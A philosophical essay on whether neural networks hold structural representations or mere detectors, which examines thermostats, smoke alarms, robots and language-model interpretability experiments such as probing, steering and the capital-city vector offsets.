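Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a similar experiment on a rat. An experimenter puts the rat in a maze it knows, distorts the co-activation among its place cells, and tests whether the rat gets worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. They expect the relation to hold only within limits, because a map that showed every paving stone would be too slow to use, and a statistical model that fits past observations too closely predicts new ones badly.

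One objection is that the structure of the vehicle causes the success and similarity plays no part, since the printer changed only the ink and the experimenter would change only the rat's brain. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses action with success. The ink and the traveller's way of reading it determine where she walks, but whether she arrives also depends on the town. Suppose the council closes the road from the bridge to the church and opens one from the station to the church. The map in the second row, with its ink unchanged, is now right for all six trips, and the map in the first row is right for only three. Success is therefore stably related to the match between map and town, but not to the ink alone.

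This is a good reply, though it gives Ramsey a little less than he might want. One of his marks of representation was that content affects what a state causes. On this account the match explains why the traveller arrives, but the ink is enough to explain why she turned left. A match can also explain success where nothing represents anything. Whether a key opens a door depends on how well its notches fit the lock, and filing down either one changes the result, but a key isn't a model of a lock. The difference seems to be that no person or mechanism works on the key as a substitute for the lock. So the causal test also needs something like decoupling. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add a similar requirement. They think a structural representation has to change in ways the system itself controls, as when a rat's place cells run through a route before the rat moves.

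### Maps and spaces

The map and the groove are each a single object with parts, but much of the literature uses the term "structural representation" for something else. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin separates four ideas that share the name, and the difference between maps and spaces matters most for networks. A structural map is a single vehicle whose inner structure mirrors the target's. A structural space is the full range of states a vehicle could be in, where the relations among those states mirror relations in the world. A thermometer has a structural space, because a higher column always goes with a hotter room. But the column has only one height at a time, so when it is at 20 degrees, no part of it represents the relation between 20 degrees and 30.

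Facchin's other two kinds both involve change. In a structural simulation, the steps of a computation mirror changes in the world, as when a shop's computer subtracts the number of goods sold from the number in stock. He thinks Ramsey originally had this kind in mind. In structural dynamics, a detector's changes over time correspond to changes in whatever it detects.

Shea makes a similar distinction using honeybees. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies systematically with the direction of the nectar. But a bee that follows the dance uses only that dance to choose its direction and doesn't compare it with others, so for Shea the dances are not a structural representation. The systematic pattern is still useful, because one mechanism can handle every direction and a slightly wrong dance sends bees in roughly the right direction. The parts of a map don't all have to be active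 at once, since the rat's place cells fire one after another, but the system has to use them together when working out what to do on a single occasion.

Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are nothing more than analog representations, the class that includes liquid thermometers and clocks with hands. This account suits structural spaces well, but it is less help to Ramsey, because he introduced internal models to contrast them with devices like the thermostat's metal strip.

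Artiga instead sorts the definitions by how much use of the structure they require. Under the weakest definition, the system only has to use the individual vehicles, and the correspondence explains why each one occurs at the right time. A cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't would qualify. A stronger definition also requires success to depend on the relations among vehicles. Artiga's example is a bee that learns to associate a colour with nectar. This learning helps the bee only if the link in its brain matches a dependable link in the world. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, the local bees learn to look for pink, and they do badly once the paint is gone.

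Shea's definition is stricter still, requiring some component to respond to the relation itself. Artiga illustrates it with a hypothesis about how brains track which features belong to the same object. The hypothesis is that cells for *yellow* and *round* fire in sync when one object is both, and other cells detect whether they are in sync. The strictest definition also requires the system to perform several different mathematical operations on the vehicles. Some insects, for instance, store a snapshot of the view from a place where they found food, and later return by moving to reduce the difference between it and what they see.

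Artiga doubts that any of these definitions identifies the distinctive class that defenders of structural representation want. Shea's definition is probably the most useful for studying networks because it gives researchers something definite to look for, namely a later component whose output depends on the relation between two encodings.

### The geometry of hidden layers

Several philosophers dispute Ramsey's view that connectionist networks mostly lack internal models. They point to the geometry of the hidden layers, where activation vectors for similar inputs often cluster. Paul and Patricia Churchland, whom Morgan quotes, claimed in 2002 that the distances among these clusters are "literally isomorphic" with similarities among categories in the world.

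Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, develop this reply with two networks. One learns to tell mines from rocks. After training, a flat boundary in activation space separates its hidden vectors for mines from those for rocks, with more and less typical examples spread out on each side. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez hold that the distances among these vectors reflect relations among real mines and rocks.

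Their other example, a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986, challenges Ramsey more directly. To explain structural representation, Ramsey had asked readers to imagine someone who works out family relationships by writing down names and joining them with arrows for "married to", "son of" and so on. She can discover relationships that nobody told her about by following the arrows. Hinton's network solved a similar problem, inferring family relationships it had not been trained on. If the diagram is a model of the family, it is hard to see why the arrangement of the network's hidden patterns couldn't be one too.

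Ramsey had already argued that cluster analysis reveals a network's representational scheme only if we first assume that the hidden units serve as representations, which the clustering doesn't show. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez answer that he looks too narrowly at the units. Nobody would assess the family diagram by asking what each name does on its own, because what matters is how the relations among the names match those in the family. They also accuse him of attacking a straw man, since he has in mind simple networks in which activity flows only from input to output. In Dan Ryder's SINBAD model of the cortex, by contrast, cells get most of their input from one another.

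Morgan expects Ramsey to reply further that the relations among hidden patterns are merely latent in the network's dispositions. Morgan answers much as he did about tacit representation, and borrows an example from Craik. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a system of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like a tide, but it modelled tides because of how it worked.

The tide predictor shows that a model need not look like its target. It helps less with hidden layers, because it produced its forecast by combining the movements of its parts, and it isn't clear that a network combines its hidden patterns in any such way. In a simple network that sorts mines from rocks, the output depends on which side of the boundary the current vector falls. Nothing measures the distance between the vectors for different mines. The clusters form a structural space, but the network may make no more use of the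 distances than vervets make of the order of pitches. The distances do help to explain why the network classifies new mines correctly, since a new vector that lands among the old ones will usually be on the same side of the boundary. But bees get the same kind of benefit from their orderly dances.

Distances in activation space could do more than this. Shea suggests that when people judge how alike two pictures are, their brains may compare the patterns of activity the pictures produce, so that the distance between the patterns stands in for the difference between the pictures. Hinton's network is also a better candidate than the mine detector, because working out an unfamiliar family relationship looks more like following arrows. Artiga allows that the claims about hidden layers may be true, but he thinks their defenders still have to show that a network does worse when the relations among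 its patterns match the world less well while each pattern still goes with the right item. Without such evidence, Ramsey can reply that the patterns are receptors in an orderly arrangement.

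## Is the difference between detectors and structural representations real?

Ramsey's theory depends on a distinction between the metal strip in a thermostat, which he counts as a mere detector, and an internal map, which he counts as a representation. In 2014 Morgan argued that there is no such distinction. Other philosophers have since replied to him and to each other, repeatedly using the metal strip as an example. The strip is a useful comparison for neural networks because a feature can be active to different degrees, much as the strip can bend by different amounts.

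### Detectors have structure too

Morgan starts from Ramsey's shade tree. As the sun sinks, the tree's shadow gets longer, so the order of the shadow's lengths matches the order of the sun's heights. A neighbour can therefore use the shadow to measure how high the sun is, and measuring instruments in general depend on correspondences like this one. The thermostat's strip, for example, curves more as the temperature falls. Morgan calls a detector like this, whose states vary in proportion to some quantity, an analog receptor. The neurons that respond to heat in fruit flies are another example.

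Other detectors seem to be only on or off. He calls these binary receptors and thinks two states are enough for a correspondence. The oil light on a car's dashboard makes fewer distinctions than the fuel gauge, but it is still a measuring instrument. He also suspects that many detectors do something more complex than their name implies. In 1988 Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond much as edge detectors in the visual cortex do, but their role in the network suggested that they were extracting information about curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that we can't tell what a unit is for just by finding out what activates it.

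A shared structure doesn't make a representation unless something uses it, and Morgan finds that detectors and structural representations don't differ in this requirement either. Ramsey objected to detectors that someone can use the shadow merely for shade. But the shadow's structure also corresponds to the sun's height, so the example should count equally against structural representations. Ramsey could answer that a structural representation has to guide behaviour towards the thing it represents, and that the behaviour of someone sitting in the shade isn't directed at the sun. But Dretske also requires a detector to guide behaviour towards the thing it represents.

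Morgan takes a precise definition of structural representation from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, who sets three conditions. The inner system must be homomorphic to an outer one, causal links between the two must maintain the homomorphism, and the inner system must guide behaviour towards the outer one. Without the homomorphism requirement, this is more or less Dretske's account of a recruited detector. Any state that reliably varies with its target is homomorphic to it, so the requirement doesn't exclude any detectors. Morgan concludes that "receptors just are structural representations".

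Body clocks show how closely the two definitions agree. A circadian clock is a chemical cycle of roughly 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the day, and both Gallistel and Dretske count it as a representation. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has a clock with a period of 47 hours. This clock regulates the fish's metabolism but isn't synchronized with anything outside the fish, so it isn't a representation under either definition.

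Morgan argues that decoupling doesn't rescue the distinction between maps and detectors, because even a decoupled structural representation need not have anything to do with a mind. A representation is decoupled when it can be used in the absence of what it represents, as when a traveller uses a map of a town she is nowhere near. Morgan's example is the plant *Lavatera cretica*, which turns its leaves overnight towards the place where the sun will rise. Its clock can keep this up for several days without sunlight.

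The plant is only a minor problem for Ramsey. He told Morgan that he might well count plants' clocks as structural representations, and he had introduced the toy car with a groove to show that mindless things can contain them. The clock is also an odd example of a detector, because it keeps time even in the dark, whereas the strip can only follow the temperature of the room. The strip is a harder case for Ramsey, because it is supposed to be a clear example of something that doesn't represent, yet it seems to have the structure and use that he requires of a structural representation.

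### The scrambled thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the strip has the structure but the thermostat doesn't use it. The strip's shape at 33 degrees is normally closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17. They imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 is closer to its shape at 17. The thermostat would work as well as before, as long as each temperature still produced its own shape and each shape still put the furnace in the right state.

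For example, a hypothetical furnace with three settings should give a room full heat at 15 degrees, half heat at 20 and none at 25.

| | At 15 degrees | At 20 degrees | At 25 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strip | bends 3 mm, full heat | bends 2 mm, half heat | bends 1 mm, off |
| Scrambled strip, furnace rewired to match | bends 2 mm, full heat | bends 1 mm, half heat | bends 3 mm, off |

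With the scrambled strip, *more curved* no longer corresponds to *colder*, but the room still gets the right heat at every temperature. A street map scrambled in the same way would stop working, because the traveller relies on its lines as well as its dots.

Artiga runs a similar test on the cricket's ear. Suppose a cell fires 50 times faster when ultrasound is present than when it isn't, and an injection raises this to 100 times. If the cell still switches on and off at the right moments, the cricket will escape bats as often as before. He also warns that something laid out like a map can fail the test. In the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the view. One hypothesis is that this layout merely saves energy by keeping connections short. If that is the only reason for it, we could move some of the cells around,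 keeping all their connections, and the animal would see just as well.

The weak point in the thermostat example is the rewiring. A simple thermostat has a single contact, which closes the furnace circuit once the strip has bent far enough. Suppose the contact closes at 2.5 mm. The furnace then comes on at 15 degrees with the ordinary strip, as it should, but only at 25 with the scrambled one. The order of the shapes therefore matters, because it lets one contact deal correctly with every cold temperature. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski go too far when they call the similarity epiphenomenal in detectors. But they are right that nothing in the thermostat responds to how one shape relates to another, since the contact responds only to how far the strip is bent now.

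They also describe a difference in what controls behaviour. A person who has walked the same route across a city many times reacts to what she sees, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. Another person has never been there and follows satellite navigation, so her choices depend on what is stored in the device as well as on the streets. Detectors work like the first walker's habits, because the surroundings determine what happens. Some bacteria, for example, steer by the earth's magnetic field, which leads them to water without oxygen. Their detectors have no causal contact with that water, but they still only react to the field.

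Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require more than inner control, since an inner process could run on its own and resemble nothing. The process also has to unfold as its target does, and the system has to succeed because of this resemblance. They imagine a system with no senses that copes with a changing environment because an inner process runs in step with the environment. The system might look like a thermostat from outside, but explaining its success would require comparing the inner process with the changes in the environment. A real system would normally also need detectors to correct the inner process when it went wrong.

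### A difference of degree

The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro argued in 2021 that detectors are the crudest structural representations. They ask us to imagine a scale whose spring gets a centimetre longer with every full gram and doesn't move in between. Its length corresponds to weight, though a little coarsely. We then replace it with a spring that moves only at every second gram, then every fourth, then every eighth, and so on until the spring moves just once, at 100 kilograms. This last spring is a switch that detects whether a load weighs at least 100 kilograms, but the springs didn't stop corresponding to weight at any point along the way.

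The springs show that correspondence comes in degrees, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski draw their line by how a system uses a correspondence, and that use can stay the same throughout the series. A grocer who reads off one length at a time isn't using the relations among lengths, whether the spring is the coarsest or the finest. Someone could also accept the gradual series and still say that its two ends are very different, just as some people are bald even though baldness has no sharp boundary. Morgan considers this reply and calls it "true, but irrelevant". In his view, a richer correspondence lets a state represent more but doesn't affect whether it represents at all.

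Nirshberg and Shapiro also respond to the scrambled thermostat example. They argue that if the scrambled strip still controls the furnace properly, its states must stand in the right relations after all, and we only need the key to see them. They compare this to a grid of cells on which four active cells form a square. If we move all the cells into a single row, we can no longer see the square, but the row can still serve as a picture as long as whatever reads it treats the right cells as neighbours.

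This is a good point about the grid, because the process that reads the grid depends on which cells count as neighbours. The scrambled thermostat has no such process, since each shape of the strip has its own separate effect on the furnace. We can write down a key that orders the shapes by temperature, but the thermostat doesn't use it. The comparison supports Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, because it shows that some process must read a hidden structure for it to count as a structural representation.

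### Can we scramble order in time?

Facchin accepts that scrambling the strip's shapes leaves the thermostat working, but he argues that every detector has another structure, which we can't scramble without stopping it from working. If the room goes from 15 degrees to 20 and then to 25, the strip must go through the matching states in the same order. Suppose the ordinary strip bends by 3 mm, then 1 mm, then 2 mm. The furnace will wrongly be off at 20 degrees and half on at 25. So the thermostat's success depends on a correspondence between the sequence of temperatures over time and the sequence of the strip's states.

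Facchin supports the general claim by supposing the opposite. If the order of a detector's states did not match the order of its target's states at all, the target could be in any state *t* whenever the detector was in state *v*. P(*t*|*v*) would then equal P(*t*), so knowing *v* would not help us predict *t*. But something is a detector only if its state makes some state of the target more likely. A reviewer of his article objected that litmus paper keeps its colour if we take it out of a liquid and then dilute the liquid. Facchin answers that the paper gives a false indication until we dip it in again, and that a correspondence can be imperfect, as it is with ordinary maps.

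This is probably the weakest step in his argument. To find out whether a relation matters, we have to change it and keep everything else the same. We can do this with the strip's shapes, because every temperature can keep its own shape and every shape its own effect, but we can't do it with order in time. The strip can bend in the wrong order only if it has the wrong shape at some temperature, which is enough to explain why the furnace fails. Nothing in the furnace records what the strip did an hour ago. A device that sounded a warning whenever the temperature had fallen twice in a row would be different, because one of its parts would have to respond to the order of the readings.

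Facchin replies that indication and structural similarity can't be rival explanations, because indication is a case of structural similarity. Perhaps it is, in a broad sense. But Shea's account of exploitation also requires some part of the thermostat to be sensitive to the order of the strip's states, and that doesn't follow from Facchin's claim.

### Robots with detectors

Even if every detector exploited a structure, most would still lack the other two features on Gładziejewski's list, decoupling and the system's ability to detect errors. Facchin looks in simple robots for detectors with these features.

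One kind of robot has sensors on its sides that make it turn away from any cube they register. It has no sensor in front, so it pushes any cube directly ahead until it passes another cube, turns away and leaves the first one behind. This gathers the cubes into heaps. The robot pushes only while none of its sensors registers a cube, so Facchin says that decoupled detectors control the pushing. His example of stronger decoupling is a robot that Inman Harvey and colleagues produced by artificial evolution to track a moving target by sight. When the target was out of view, one unit in the robot's network kept feeding its own noisy output back into itself, which made the robot spin on the spot until the target came into view.

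Neither example is much like consulting a map of a town you aren't in. When the first robot's sensors are inactive, they correctly indicate that no cube is beside them. The second robot does act without contact with its target, but the noise that makes it spin doesn't correspond to the target's position or movement. Decoupling bears on representation only if the system uses a vehicle's correspondence with its target while the two are out of contact. It isn't enough for the vehicle to correspond to its target at some times and be active without it at others.

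Facchin's best case is a robot by Simon Bovet, which has a small network for each of its senses and for its motors. Each network compares the current state of its sense with the state predicted from the other networks' signals. For example, the scene before the camera should expand when the robot rolls forward. Any mismatch spreads to the other networks, and mismatches drive the motors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze by turning towards the side on which it had been touched. Its networks contain only units that Facchin counts as receptors, yet the robot had no contact with the reward at the start of each trial, and it responded to its own errors throughout.

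This robot may well meet all four conditions, but it no longer obviously contains only detectors in Ramsey's sense. Facchin notes that it behaves as if it were comparing its input with predictions from an internal model, so a defender of structural representations could say that its units together form a simple structural representation. Facchin expects this reply, so he goes on to describe a device that he thinks nobody would say has representations.

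### The smoke alarm with a capacitor

Facchin begins with a smoke alarm in a building. Smoke enters a chamber and deflects a beam of light onto a light-sensitive surface. This closes a switch, which sends current to the bell. He supposes that fires in the building also produce heavy, poisonous fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm is on the ceiling, where the fumes never reach it, but we want it to ring until the fumes are gone.

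We can do this by putting a capacitor, which stores charge, between the switch and the bell. The capacitor charges while the fire burns. When the smoke clears and the switch opens, the stored charge keeps the bell ringing for a while. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the amount of charge indicates the amount of fumes, although neither affects the other.

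Facchin then checks the capacitor against the list. Its charge has to go through the right states in the right order, or the bell will stop too early or too late. By his argument about time, this gives the capacitor a structural correspondence with the fumes, which the alarm exploits. The capacitor is also strongly decoupled, since the alarm never touches the fumes.

He adds a timer and a heat-sensitive strip so that the alarm can detect errors. The timer starts when the first switch closes. If it runs out, it opens a second switch and silences the bell. A real fire heats the strip, which stops the timer, so the bell keeps ringing. If there is no heat, the light-sensitive surface has probably responded in error, and the alarm shuts itself off.

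The capacitor now meets all four conditions. But it seems to be just a battery that keeps a bell ringing, and we can understand the whole device without saying that one part represents fumes. Facchin concludes that the four conditions don't describe what it takes to function as a representation. He adds that the timer and the strip change nothing about how the capacitor works. If the capacitor didn't represent fumes before we installed them, it is hard to see why it would afterwards. This is a strong argument against making error detection part of the definition.

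The capacitor may be more than a battery. If we swapped it for a much larger one, the bell would keep ringing long after the fumes had gone. The alarm stops at the right time because the charge runs down about as fast as the fumes disperse. Facchin would answer that this kind of match also explains a gun's success, because a gun goes off at random if its firing pin doesn't move in step with its trigger. But the trigger moves the firing pin, whereas the capacitor runs down without any contact with the fumes. In that respect it looks rather like the system without senses that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined.

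So a defender of structural representations can say that the capacitor is a very simple model of the fumes, no stranger than the groove in Ramsey's toy car, or she can require some part of the system to respond to relations among the representational vehicle's states. The capacitor fails this test because the bell responds only to the current it is receiving now.

### Which replies work?

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, grant Facchin's examples for the sake of argument and describe several possible responses. One is to look for a fifth condition that maps meet and detectors don't, though they admit that nobody has a good candidate. Another is to make the existing conditions more precise. Even if a thermostat depends on a correspondence in time, this is much weaker than the correspondence a rat would need to compare routes it hasn't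 taken. They also consider treating the difference as one of degree, measured by how many relations a system can exploit or how far its inner activity depends on present stimulation.

Their remaining option is to accept that some detectors represent. They think this would concede little, because Facchin had to add "several bells and whistles" to ordinary detectors before they met all the conditions. A single neuron that fires at a stimulus still wouldn't qualify. This is fair, but it means that structure barely helps distinguish representations from ordinary detectors. If Facchin is right about order in time, every detector already exploits a structural correspondence, and ordinary detectors fail only the conditions on decoupling and error detection. Making the conditions more precise seems the better option.

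Artiga thinks the two sides disagree partly because they use different definitions of structural representation. Morgan and Facchin rely on the loosest of the definitions he distinguishes, which detectors meet. Those who defend the distinction usually have a stricter definition in mind, and many detectors don't meet it.

But he doesn't think the stricter reading saves Ramsey's contrast. Suppose that detectors and cognitive maps both use structural correspondences in some sense, but only the maps are clear cases of representation. Then the maps must be clearer cases because of something detectors lack. An obvious candidate is that the maps can be used when their target is absent, so structure may not be what makes them representations at all.

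Harvey's spinning robot has inner activity while its target is absent, but that activity doesn't usefully correspond to the target, so it is hard to see what it would represent. A rat that mentally runs through possible routes before it moves needs both the inner activity and a match between that activity and the maze. Because the target is absent, it is clear that something is standing in for it, and the match explains how the stand-in can help.

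Artiga's other worry is harder to answer. The properties required by strict definitions of structural representation don't reliably occur together. A part of the brain might respond to whether two cells fire in sync and still work only on what the animal is looking at now. A plant's clock can run for days in the dark even though nothing in the plant compares the clock's states with each other. "Structural representation" may therefore be a name for several abilities that a system can have separately. Researchers would then have to test a network for each ability, because finding one wouldn't show that the network had the others.

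### What each position implies for a network feature

Four positions remain, and they give different verdicts on something like the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hold that structural representations differ in kind from detectors because they work differently. On their view, if the bridge feature only makes certain words more likely when it is active, it is a detector, however many languages and pictures activate it. It could belong to a structural representation if later layers responded to how its activity relates to the activity of other features, and if the model did better because those relations matched relations in the world. They would also look for activity that the input doesn't fully determine. This position has the best support, as long as we take it to be about what the later parts of a system respond to. Something either responds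 to the relations or doesn't, however finely the states are divided. It is harder to settle whether the word "representation" should be reserved for systems in which something responds to the relations.

If Nirshberg and Shapiro are right, detectors and structural representations differ in degree. The bridge feature is a coarse structural representation, and an encoding of a whole board or a set of cities may be a much richer one. Researchers could compare how many distinctions each encoding makes, how many of its relations the model uses, and how much the encoding can do without matching input. They wouldn't need to decide where representation begins.

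For Morgan, detectors and structural representations both count as representations. Even if the feature is a simple detector, it can represent the bridge if its activity reliably varies with mentions of the bridge, training gave it its role because of this, and it guides what the model does. The usual evidence from correlation and intervention provides much of the support needed to show that the feature meets these conditions. But a thermostat's strip also counts as a representation by this standard, so calling the feature a representation tells us little about how the model works.

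Facchin's argument implies that neither detectors nor structural representations qualify as representations. Finding a map-like structure in a network wouldn't be enough, even if later layers used it, the model could run it without matching input, and the model corrected its own errors, because all of this could be true of something that only passes causal influence along. His argument doesn't cover input-output representations, so some states might still stand for the numbers or probabilities that a network computes with. But a researcher who wanted to say that the bridge feature represents a bridge would need some other account of what makes it a representation, and more evidence about its structure couldn't supply one.

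## What test would tell the two apart inside a network?

Researchers can read and change any activation in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a frog or a rat. They need an experiment that would give different results for a detector and a structural representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) made a start in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* by turning widely accepted conditions on representation into experiments on language models. Her experiments are good at showing whether a model uses some piece of information, but a detector could pass all of them.

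### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding divides a model into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation vector, and a downstream part, the consumer, which turns that vector into an output. She gives three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

Her Information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. Write Z for the property, h for the activations and H for uncertainty in bits. The information is

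I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

which is how much we reduce our uncertainty about Z by learning h. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe guesses the number of the subject in sentences it hasn't seen, with an average error (its cross-entropy) of 0.2 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than the probe's error, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

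Under the Use criterion, the model has to rely on that information. An experimenter removes the information about number, leaves information about other properties alone, and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way. For example, if a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children", removing the information about number should move both towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the experimenter has probably disturbed something else. Nobody knows in advance how the downstream part of the model decodes the information, so Harding suggests training several probes to represent different ways it might do so, and checking that the intervention makes all of them less certain.

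The Misrepresentation criterion is that the activations can get the property wrong. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter could change the activations until the probes read "noun". If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

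*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. Harding tied them to a task deliberately, and she offers them as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient. The bigger limitation for telling detectors from structural representations is that the smoke alarm meets all three criteria. It meets the third because correcting its circuit when burnt toast sets it off would keep the sprinklers from running.

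The alarm passes because Harding's criteria cover only how much information a state carries and whether the system uses it, not how the possible states relate to each other. This is true even when the information is about a relation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a variable that records whether two faces show the same expression. A single variable encodes this relation, much as a warning light might. In a structural representation, a relation between two encodings would have to stand for the relation between the faces.

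### Four cities on a road

Suppose cities a, b, c and d lie in that order along a straight road, with b, c and d 100, 200 and 500 kilometres from a. A network encodes the four cities as 0, 1, 2 and 5 along one direction in activation space. The difference between two codes therefore gives the distance between the two cities in hundreds of kilometres.

Two consumers could read these codes. One looks up a stored response for each code, such as the name of the city's mayor. The other subtracts one code from another and reports the size of the difference as a distance. Now we swap the codes of b and d, so that b is 5 and d is 1.

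| Pair of cities | True distance | Difference before the swap | Difference after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a and d | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| b and c | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b and d | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| c and d | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The consumer that subtracts now gets four of the six distances wrong. The one that looks up mayors still gets all four right, as long as each city's new code keeps that city's response, so that 5 now leads to b's mayor and 1 to d's. (The scrambled thermostat worked in the same way.)

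The swap doesn't change how much information the codes carry about which city is meant. If the cities are equally likely, the codes carry 2 bits both before and after the swap. So a measure of information can't detect a change that ruins one of the consumers.

### Williams's two questions

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) uses Shea's account of exploited correspondence to ask two questions about a network.

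One question is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the relation between the activations. Williams borrows an example of Shea's in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their hues might happen to correspond to something in the world, but no process in the brain takes the difference between two hues as input. Sensitivity to one relation also doesn't imply sensitivity to others. A network might respond to the offset from one vector to another (the result of subtracting them) without responding to distances in general.

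The other question, about success relevance, is whether the system does well because the relation matches a relation in the target. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

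The consumer that subtracts city codes passes both parts of the test, because its output depends on the differences between codes and is correct only when those differences match distances along the road. The consumer that looks up mayors fails the first part.

Success relevance is harder to establish in a language model because one internal structure can match several things outside it. An arrangement of country and capital names might match the facts about which city is the capital of which country, or the statistics of which names people write near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because a theory developed for simple word embeddings, which are learned from which words appear near each other, also captures much of the geometry inside large language models.

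Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two. The real capitals and the word statistics probably differ in places, since people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust a layer's geometry to fit the real capitals more closely, separately adjust it to fit the word statistics, and see which change helps the model more. What counts as helping depends on what training rewarded, and this matters a good deal for whether a model trained only on text can represent real places.

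### Where the usual methods stop

Decoding a property with a probe gives only an upper bound on the information a model could use, and the model may use much less, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) found that every layer of the models it tested, versions of Google's early language model BERT, encoded where relative clauses began and ended. But only the information in the middle layers affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs in the way English grammar predicts. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that recent, openly available models could also encode new meanings defined in a prompt and still struggle to use them in simple tasks.

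Decoding can improve without structure improving. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measured how easily a variable could be decoded and how parallel the directions encoding it were. For one variable, the model's response, decoding improved while the directions became less parallel.

Similarity analysis measures structure directly. Researchers measure the distance between the activation vectors for each pair of inputs, measure how different the corresponding things are, and check whether the two sets of measurements match. The original city codes would get a perfect score, because the six differences between them equal the six distances along the road. They would get the same score even if the only consumer were the one that looks up mayors.

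Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy structural theories of representation, partly because their encodings of colour words are arranged somewhat like colours in human perception. Their structural condition requires only that the inner structure mirror the outer one. They discuss interventions elsewhere, but as evidence that activations have effects. If an account also requires the system to use the match, the colour result is only a reason to test for that use.

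Steering tests for causal effects, but usually those of one activation at a time. If we change b's code from 1 to 5, one consumer outputs the wrong mayor and the other outputs 500 kilometres as the distance from a to b. Both outputs change, so successful steering doesn't show which consumer the network has. Steering is also less reliable than its best-known demonstrations suggest. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), some concepts resist steering, and an intervention that works on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on particular inputs. Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the concept is located in the layer the researchers changed.

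### From Poland to Warsaw

Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from an experiment on capital cities, based on an idea from earlier work on word embeddings. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a result close to the vector for "Rome". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for something similar in language models that answer questions, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*.

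They gave GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers, the capital of France as an example and asked it for the capital of Poland. At each layer they decoded the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. For several layers the word was "Poland". At layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw" because that layer's feedforward network had added a particular vector to the activations.

Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and inserted it while the model was reading strings of unrelated words, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The strings contained no cue to name a capital, and the model would normally have continued the pattern with "China". When the vector replaced the later feedforward outputs, the model's top prediction became "Beijing". Across all the countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth to about third in the model's ranking of possible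 next words, and it became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases.

In about 37% of cases the intervention had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated less often mentioned countries with their capitals. Sometimes the intervention produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, and only when the model had to recall the answer from training. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model could answer without many of its feedforward layers.

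Williams treats the result as a hint that models are sensitive to relations between vectors, but stresses the failures. The relation that matters here is the offset between a country and its capital. Suppose two countries have the codes (1, 0) and (2, 0) and their capitals have the codes (1, 3) and (2, 3). Adding (0, 3) takes each country to its capital because both pairs have the same offset. If the second capital were at (5, 3), the same addition would miss it. So the model's success does depend on how the codes are arranged. But the addition acts on one country at a time and compares nothing, rather like the single contact in a thermostat that responds to every cold temperature.

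Williams goes further and speculates that the model works out the offset from France to Paris in the prompt and then applies it to Poland. That would be sensitivity to a relation in the full sense. Merullo and colleagues didn't test this, since they supplied the offset themselves. One test would be to change the offset between the activations for "France" and "Paris" and see whether the answer for Poland moves by the same amount.

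### What has to stay fixed

Whether scrambling does any damage depends on how much rewiring we allow. The consumer that looked up mayors still worked after we swapped b and d only because we rewired it. We can rewire the consumer that subtracts too, by adding a step in front of it that turns every 5 into a 1 and every 1 into a 5, and then all six distances come out right again. If we allow no rewiring, both consumers fail, because the first now gives b's mayor for d and d's mayor for b.

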